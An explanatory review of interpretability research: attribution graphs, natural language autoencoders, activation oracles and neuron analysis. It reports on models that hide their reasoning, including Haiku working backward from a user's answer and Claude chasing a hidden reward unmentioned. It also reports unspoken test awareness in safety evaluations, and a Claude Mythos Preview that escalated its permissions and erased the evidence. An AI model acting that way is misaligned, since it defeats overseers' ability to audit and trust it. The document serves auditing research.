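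By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, 55 nodes remained. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features explain, was 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score to 0.87, and keeping 27 lowered it to 0.58.

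Researchers then group features that play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The team merged them into one "supernode" because all that mattered was that the word starts with D. They tried to automate this step with clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They also found that labels written by people were more reliable than those from their automated pipeline.

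People make labelling mistakes too. When the team studied addition, they could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The plots showed that they had mislabelled several features when they had only text examples to go on. For example, they had thought a feature was for any sum that ends in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Most topics don't have a complete set of inputs for checking labels this way.

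### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found in the graph that it both works out the state first and uses a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. To work out the answer through the state, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both of these lead to "say Austin". The memorized link appears as direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

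The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the activations to a negative multiple of their original values:

- With "Dallas" inhibited, the "Texas" features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals.
- With "capital" inhibited, "say a capital" became weaker and "Texas" hardly changed.
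- With "say a capital" inhibited, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places other than US states, but some needed stronger activations.

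The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence for the graph than the changes in other features. During these tests, the researchers freeze the attention weights and hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so inhibiting "Dallas" may weaken "Texas" only because of how the experiment works. Later effects, including the answer, could have contradicted the graph but did not. The researchers had also chosen the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

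The tests are still coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features, and they often try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They set features to negative values because setting them to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

### Rhymes, sums and a suggested answer

Haiku also chooses some rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed both features and added one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

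In 25 other poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no feature for the word. A later section describes how a natural language autoencoder reveals the same planning behaviour.

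For 36 + 59, Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph showed no sign of this.

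In another test, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user said in the prompt that they had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the suggested 4 by 5. Inhibiting the features for either number made 0.8 less likely. Someone reading only Haiku's written reasoning would have had no reason to suspect that it had worked backward from the user's answer. But the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find, and they did not explain why Haiku used the suggested answer.

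### Most prompts give no satisfying explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are all successes. According to Anthropic, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of tens of words. If each prompt takes three hours and one in four succeeds, each useful explanation takes about 12 hours of work. Anthropic writes that the method would have to improve to handle the thousands of words of reasoning that modern models produce, and that AI might help people read the graphs.

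Error terms sometimes hide the mechanism. The team scrambled the spelling and capitals in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data, but it is the kind of input a safety team would want to understand.

The graph includes only active features, but inactive ones can matter as well. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the "can't answer" features are off. The team found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

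Many features are also too specific. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, although each prompt activated features that promote the word. Larger CLTs had even narrower features, which need more grouping by hand.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The agreement became much worse over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

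### Bringing attention back in

Freezing attention leaves the most serious gap in the graph. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why an attention head attended to it. Elhage and colleagues had already explained that step in a two-layer model in 2021.

The same happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks B, and the graph traces this to the letter B next to the right answer but does not explain how Haiku identified that answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

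A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with each earlier one. The score for a pair of tokens, before the model converts the scores into attention weights, can be divided among pairs of features:

score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here qᵢ is the activation of feature i on the current token, kⱼ is the activation of feature j on the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ is a fixed weight for that head. In the example, suppose an "Aunt" feature has an activation of 2 on the last token, a "comes after Aunt" feature has an activation of 3 on "Sally", and the weight is 0.5. This pair would contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The method is difficult because there are so many pairs. If each token has 200 active features, one head has 40,000 pairs for every two tokens.

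In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explained attention patterns through interactions between features and added the results to attribution graphs. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which an attention head compares tokens into a few interpretable components. A token gets a high score when its features line up with the current token's in these components.

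### Open tools, training costs and a replication

Outside researchers can now make attribution graphs for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, and a website on Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed the library with Decode Research. It computes a graph from existing transcoders, displays it and lets users test it by changing features.

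Someone has to train the transcoders first. Ameisen and colleagues did not publish the computing used for Haiku, but they estimated what CLTs would take for two of Google's open models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | GPU-hours (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The larger model needs 18 times as much computing, partly because each feature has a separate output vector for every later layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 entries, so a CLT with 2 million features has about 67 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model. Separate transcoders for each layer have far fewer parameters per feature but need more features. The team found that CLTs did as well or better when both used the same amount of computing for training. Researchers can also build the graphs from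 the model's own neurons without any training, but these graphs scored worse on the team's measures.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on GPT-2 small, using the year task from the previous section. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens, a tenth of the number in Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 2B. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model had a token accuracy of 59 per cent, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results.

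For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the graph led to features that promote large numbers, as expected. But they worked somewhat differently from the neurons that earlier researchers had found by hand, which raise the scores of years later than the one in the prompt and lower the scores of earlier ones. The most influential CLT feature for the answer "18" promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the prompt gave 1790. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years between 1706 and 1714, and promoted endings from just over 10 to about 30. These differences may have arisen because the CLT divided the computation differently from the model, or because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier researchers averaged over many.

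### Labelling 100 features instead of 4,188

A graph is easier to interpret if a language model labels its features, but even a short prompt activates thousands of them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) therefore prunes the features before labeling them. The paper uses public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B and tests two tasks, IOI and completing Python documentation.

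They score each active feature with a version of attribution patching and keep the features with the highest scores. A refined version also checks whether features near the cut-off have a larger effect when combined with those already selected. GPT-5.2 then labels each remaining feature from 40 examples, and GPT-5 mini tests the label. Labeling and testing cost about $0.0235 per feature, and the test accounts for more than half of that.

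An average prompt has 4,188 active features in the Llama CLT and 5,190 in the Gemma CLT. Labelling them all would cost:

4,188 × $0.0235 = $98.42 for Llama

5,190 × $0.0235 = $121.97 for Gemma

With only 100 features, the cost is at most $2.35, 42 to 52 times less. The real saving may differ because these totals count a feature once for every token on which it is active, although it needs only one label. The price per feature used in these totals is also high. At the $0.0061 that Paulo and colleagues paid for a label and a test on 100 passages, Llama's 4,188 features would cost about $25.

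Labels can also be reused. Over 2,000 prompts, the pruned circuits contained only about 4,400 different features for Llama and 4,000 for Gemma. Labelling these would cost $103 and $94, compared with $12,321 and $10,011 for the full dictionaries. But prompts written from templates activate many of the same features, so varied prompts would probably need more labels. Selecting the features for 2,000 prompts took about 24 hours on one A40 graphics processor. Patching each feature separately took about 200 hours and worked worse, because most features had no measurable effect alone.

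The savings come at the expense of faithfulness, which Chen and colleagues measure as the share of the model's logit difference that the pruned circuit recovers. These are the IOI results for the refined version of their method, with the corresponding labelling costs:

| Features kept per prompt | Maximum labelling cost | Faithfulness, Llama | Faithfulness, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.18 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
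| 100 | $2.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | $4.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 400 | $9.40 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 800 | $18.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

A $2.35 explanation therefore leaves out more than half of the effect. A circuit costing under $20 recovers most of it, but a person has to make sense of 800 features. The results for Gemma also varied widely between prompts.

Pruning can remove parts that a reader would want to see. In a prompt about Arthur and Ruby, one Llama feature responded to the "and" that joins the two names. This feature remained in the 100-feature circuit but not in the 50-feature one, although the smaller circuit was nearly as faithful on average.

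The labels vary in quality. For Llama on the documentation task, Chen and colleagues measured how well a label separates passages that strongly activate the feature from those that don't, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.58 with 50 features per prompt and 0.40 with 100, so the additional features were harder to describe. The pipeline also labels and tests each feature separately, so a person still has to group the features and work out how they produce the answer together.

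## Natural language autoencoders: models trained to put activations into words

In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which produce ordinary text rather than an attribution graph. An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and used them to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

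An NLA reconstructs activations as an SAE does, but with an English description in place of the sparse code (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The model that writes the description, called the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study (the target). Its prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector and one placeholder token. A program replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a fixed constant, and the verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. It receives neither the text the target was processing nor the target's answer.

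The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, but it keeps only the layers up to the one the activation comes from. For the three Claude models, that layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. The reconstructor processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear function converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, kitft's *NLA Models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion.

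Training lowers the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same score as for SAEs:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

h̄ is the average activation. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6). The error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that is typical, and guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

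### From summaries to reinforcement learning

A plain copy of the target writes nonsense when given one of its own middle-layer activations, because it has never received one as input before, so the team gives both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage that breaks off at a random point and lists the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that ended in "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the next words had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty.

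The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the target's activation where the passage stops, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Claude writes the summaries by guessing what a model might be processing, based on the text and without access to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases.

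The two models then train together without summaries. An SAE's encoder can learn from the reconstruction error through gradients, but gradients cannot pass through sampled text, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors receive higher rewards. Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The average is 0.25, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to lower its error on all four.

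FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs in Anthropic's paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why the text stays readable

The objective gives a high reward to any text that the reconstructor can decode into the activation, even if the text is false or unreadable. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the passage the target was processing so that the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it.

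The warm start prevents most of this because the verbalizer starts with coherent summaries, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from drifting far from them. In early runs without a warm start, some NLAs degenerated into garbled text while their FVE kept rising. The explanations sometimes quote sentences word for word, but they can't copy a whole training passage because they are limited to just under 500 tokens and the passages are longer.

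To check whether the explanations contained a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the writing got worse as training went on, and explanations can still be false when read in their ordinary sense.

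### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and Claude answered in Russian. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the NLA's explanations already referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

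They then studied five transcripts in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the explanations for names of languages. The language Claude switched to appeared well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The explanations described a user whose real first language was not English.

This led the team to suspect that some training prompts may have been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language, which would teach a model to look for hints of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched for such examples and found them. Retraining a model without them would be a stronger test of the cause, but the NLA had helped the team find a fault they could repair.

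An NLA can also provide a hypothesis for a slower method to check. In another test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this hypothesis. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

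### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

The rhyme from the previous section, in which Haiku 3.5 planned the word "rabbit" at the line break, also works on Opus 4.6. At the same point, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times. The team edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target's activation at the line break:

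h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Δ is the reconstruction of the edited text minus the reconstruction of the original text, and α sets the strength. If α is 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

At that strength and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

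The steering result may simply reflect that a vector made from text about mice makes any model more likely to write "mouse". In a second experiment that addresses this, the user asked Claude for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Claude at a single token, using the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not tell it to. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

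### Suspecting a test without saying so

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it and behaves differently as a result. Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this only works if the model writes its suspicions down. Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026) gave this limitation as a reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to concentrate on unspoken reasoning, since Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could.

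Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured Opus 4.6's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested, using 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they chose 50 random tokens from Claude's responses, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97 per cent.

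Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the research, gives these rates:

| Setting | Transcripts with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Conversations on claude.ai whose users allowed training on them | Under 1% |

Claude never voiced suspicion in the destructive coding test. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those, Claude's own text showed no awareness.

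These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. If 0.6 per cent of explanations mention a test, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 26 per cent. Sampling 100 tokens would raise it to 45 per cent. A rate of 26 per cent therefore does not mean that Claude was 26 per cent sure it was being tested, or that it was sure on a quarter of the problems. The team recommends using the numbers only for comparisons.

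Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moves as it should:

- It was higher on tests than in ordinary use. In 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering Claude towards the idea of being tested raised it, and steering away lowered it. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the idea when it is there, but says less about how often it occurs naturally.
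- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged every time, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The measure also missed cases. In a test that gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than the NLA detected such suspicion. The measure sampled only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the voiced suspicion did not mention a test.

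Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its audits. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the NLA explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. A later section covers controlled tests in which auditors look for a goal that researchers have hidden in a model.

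### The cost of training and of reading a transcript

Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71:

1.5 days × 24 hours × 16 processors = 576 GPU-hours

At the $1.79 per GPU-hour that Choi and colleagues paid to score their neuron labels, this training would cost about $1,030, though H100s may be more expensive. The figure covers only one layer and excludes the warm start and Claude's summaries. Independent developers can afford training at this scale. ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* describes an NLA for a model of the same size. Its FVE was 53 per cent at the start of reinforcement learning and levelled off at about 78 per cent after 800 steps.

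Using an NLA is expensive because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes 5 million output tokens. Since the verbalizer is as large as the target, this takes very roughly 500 times as much computation as the target needs to process the transcript once. The costs below assume a price of $25 per million output tokens, which is plausible for a large commercial model. A small open model would be much cheaper.

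| What the NLA explains | Explanations | Output tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | $125 |
| The average of every 16 tokens | 625 | 312,500 | $7.81 |
| 50 random tokens | 50 | 25,000 | $0.63 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and many transcripts in real audits are longer. They also rule out running one on every token while a model is in training. People with small projects can use NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B for free on Neuronpedia. The default limit is 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*), so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take a little over five hours.

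Averaging neighbouring activations saves money but can hide signals. Bazzani and Mossing tried it on Qwen3-8B in two situations. In models trained to conceal a secret word, signs of the word appeared mostly at the start of the reply, so wider averages diluted them. When Qwen had invented a fact because a tool was broken, signs of the invention appeared throughout the made-up passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the window became wider than the passage.

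Auditors may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA's fraction of variance explained (FVE) drops only slightly on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on the original models to 12 versions fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The secret word appeared in the verbalizers' output at 14 to 27 per cent of positions.

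An NLA trained on one layer can also work on others. In a small replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a verbalizer trained on layer 20 received activations from all 28 layers. For layers 10 to 25, reconstructions from its explanations were more accurate than guessing the average activation. In more than 40 per cent of cases, the right activation was among the 10 of 500 candidates closest to the reconstruction, compared with 2 per cent by chance. A few NLAs might therefore cover most of a network.

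### Invented details

NLAs confabulate, meaning they state false details with confidence. The explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 explanations and compare them with the text. About 64 per cent of claims about the general theme were true, compared with only 28 per cent of claims that named a person or other entity and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For instance, the NLA's explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage does not mention.

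Claims that appeared in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across explanations and try to confirm them by other means. They could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows how often an NLA is wrong about the model's reasoning, which is what an auditor wants to learn about.

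*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the NLAs' claims either contradicted the source text or were unsupported by it. In one case, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Some of these surnames look a little like the real one, which may be how they helped the reconstructor.

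The same explanations were still informative. A language model that read only the explanation picked the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. The confabulation figures may also be too high, because a correct statement about the target's reasoning would count as unsupported if the text contained no evidence for it.

Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences increased as the FVE rose. Anthropic had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for its Claude models. Neither result suggests that more training on reconstruction will make the explanations more truthful.

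They argue that the standard reward is part of the problem because it ignores some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the remaining two average (0, 0), the same as all four, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the verbalizer gets no reward for this information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose (1, 0).

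| Share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support | Anthropic's released NLA | Standard NLA trained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | None | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA was about as informative as the standard method, but most of its claims still lacked support.

### False summaries and shorter explanations

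If Claude's summaries shape what an NLA writes, mistakes in the summaries might persist through training. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by ending every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Because the sentence never varied, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up tokens that could have carried some.

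They then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one, although a judge rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims as true. The normal NLA's share of true claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end of training. The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and the Opus 4.6 NLA is far more accurate. But it shows that an NLA can have a good FVE even when almost none of its claims are true.

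One reason may be that the last token of the text matters most for reconstruction. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted that token correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

Experiments with shorter explanations of Qwen3-8B's activations support the same conclusion. A small penalty for each token the verbalizer wrote made explanations 28 per cent shorter with no loss of FVE. A somewhat larger penalty shortened them by about 40 per cent and lowered the FVE by only 0.015. Part of the reduction came from terser wording, but some of the text in the usual explanations probably doesn't help the reconstruction. Under the heaviest penalty, the verbalizer mostly repeated the last few words of the input, which a human reader already has.

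An NLA can also miss the reasoning that leads to an answer. In one test, Gemma 3 27B had to answer competition mathematics problems without writing out any steps. On the 123 easiest problems, only about 16 per cent of the explanations before correct answers looked at all like a chain of reasoning. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent explanations from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor did as well with the best of ten invented explanations as with the real one, so a good reconstruction does not prove that the verbalizer has described the model's own reasoning.

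### When more training stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that more closely resemble an auditor's work. In one set, Qwen3-8B had to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. It was usually more accurate when given the NLA's explanations of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not report when asked. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so this benefit may be smaller for strong models.

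All the scores improved in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. A developer who trains for the highest FVE may therefore spend more on training and get a less useful tool.

They also tried to reduce false claims by using Claude to reward accurate statements and penalize inaccurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, since a vague statement is harder to get wrong. Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate without much loss on most of the other tests.

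The explanations were less useful for working out why a model had given a wrong answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. A claim that it would counted as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by 15 points or less. Agents with tools for reading activations, including NLAs, predicted no better than agents that read only the transcript. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

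### Activation oracles answer questions instead

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations together with a question about them, such as whether the text is in French. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included yes-or-no classification, questions about a model's instructions, and predicting the words before or after an activation. Training took 10 H100 hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama 3.3 70B, far less than the 576 hours for Gemma's NLA.

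One test of the oracles used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but it named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

An oracle suits a researcher who already has a specific question. In the case of the Russian replies, nobody would have thought to ask whether Claude believed that the user's English was a translation. The question can also lead the oracle to a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question moved an oracle's score by up to 10 per cent. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the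 training data, the number of layers and the way the oracle receives activations. These changes made the oracles much easier to use but only marginally more capable.

Since a verbalizer has already learned to interpret activations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried turning partly trained verbalizers for Opus 4.6 into oracles. These did better than an oracle without this preparation, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably help. The team compared this approach with PastLens, a form of pretraining that takes less compute, in which a model receives an activation and learns to reproduce up to 50 of the preceding tokens. PastLens needs no reconstructor or reinforcement learning, and its oracles were often about as good. After two or three million training sequences, though, they ignored the question on one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text instead.

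## The return to neurons, studied by AI research agents

Sparse autoencoders, cross-layer transcoders and natural language autoencoders all require training a second model, which always misses or distorts part of the first. Studying a model's own neurons requires no second model and uses the exact activations, but most researchers stopped doing it because so many neurons looked polysemantic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

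Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the nearly 26,000-word essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Cammarata more modestly describes it as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and benefits if customers believe that models are easy to understand. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

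### Cats, cars and dogs

A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network combined the two only because they don't interfere with each other, and many other pairs would have worked as well. The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) explains that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and researchers misread it because they described it in terms of objects.

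The second classic example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later neurons would read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another circuit like it and knows of no published example. This removes an important piece of evidence for superposition, though it doesn't show that superposition never happens.

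Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. By his account, 99 to 100 per cent of them are in the new version.

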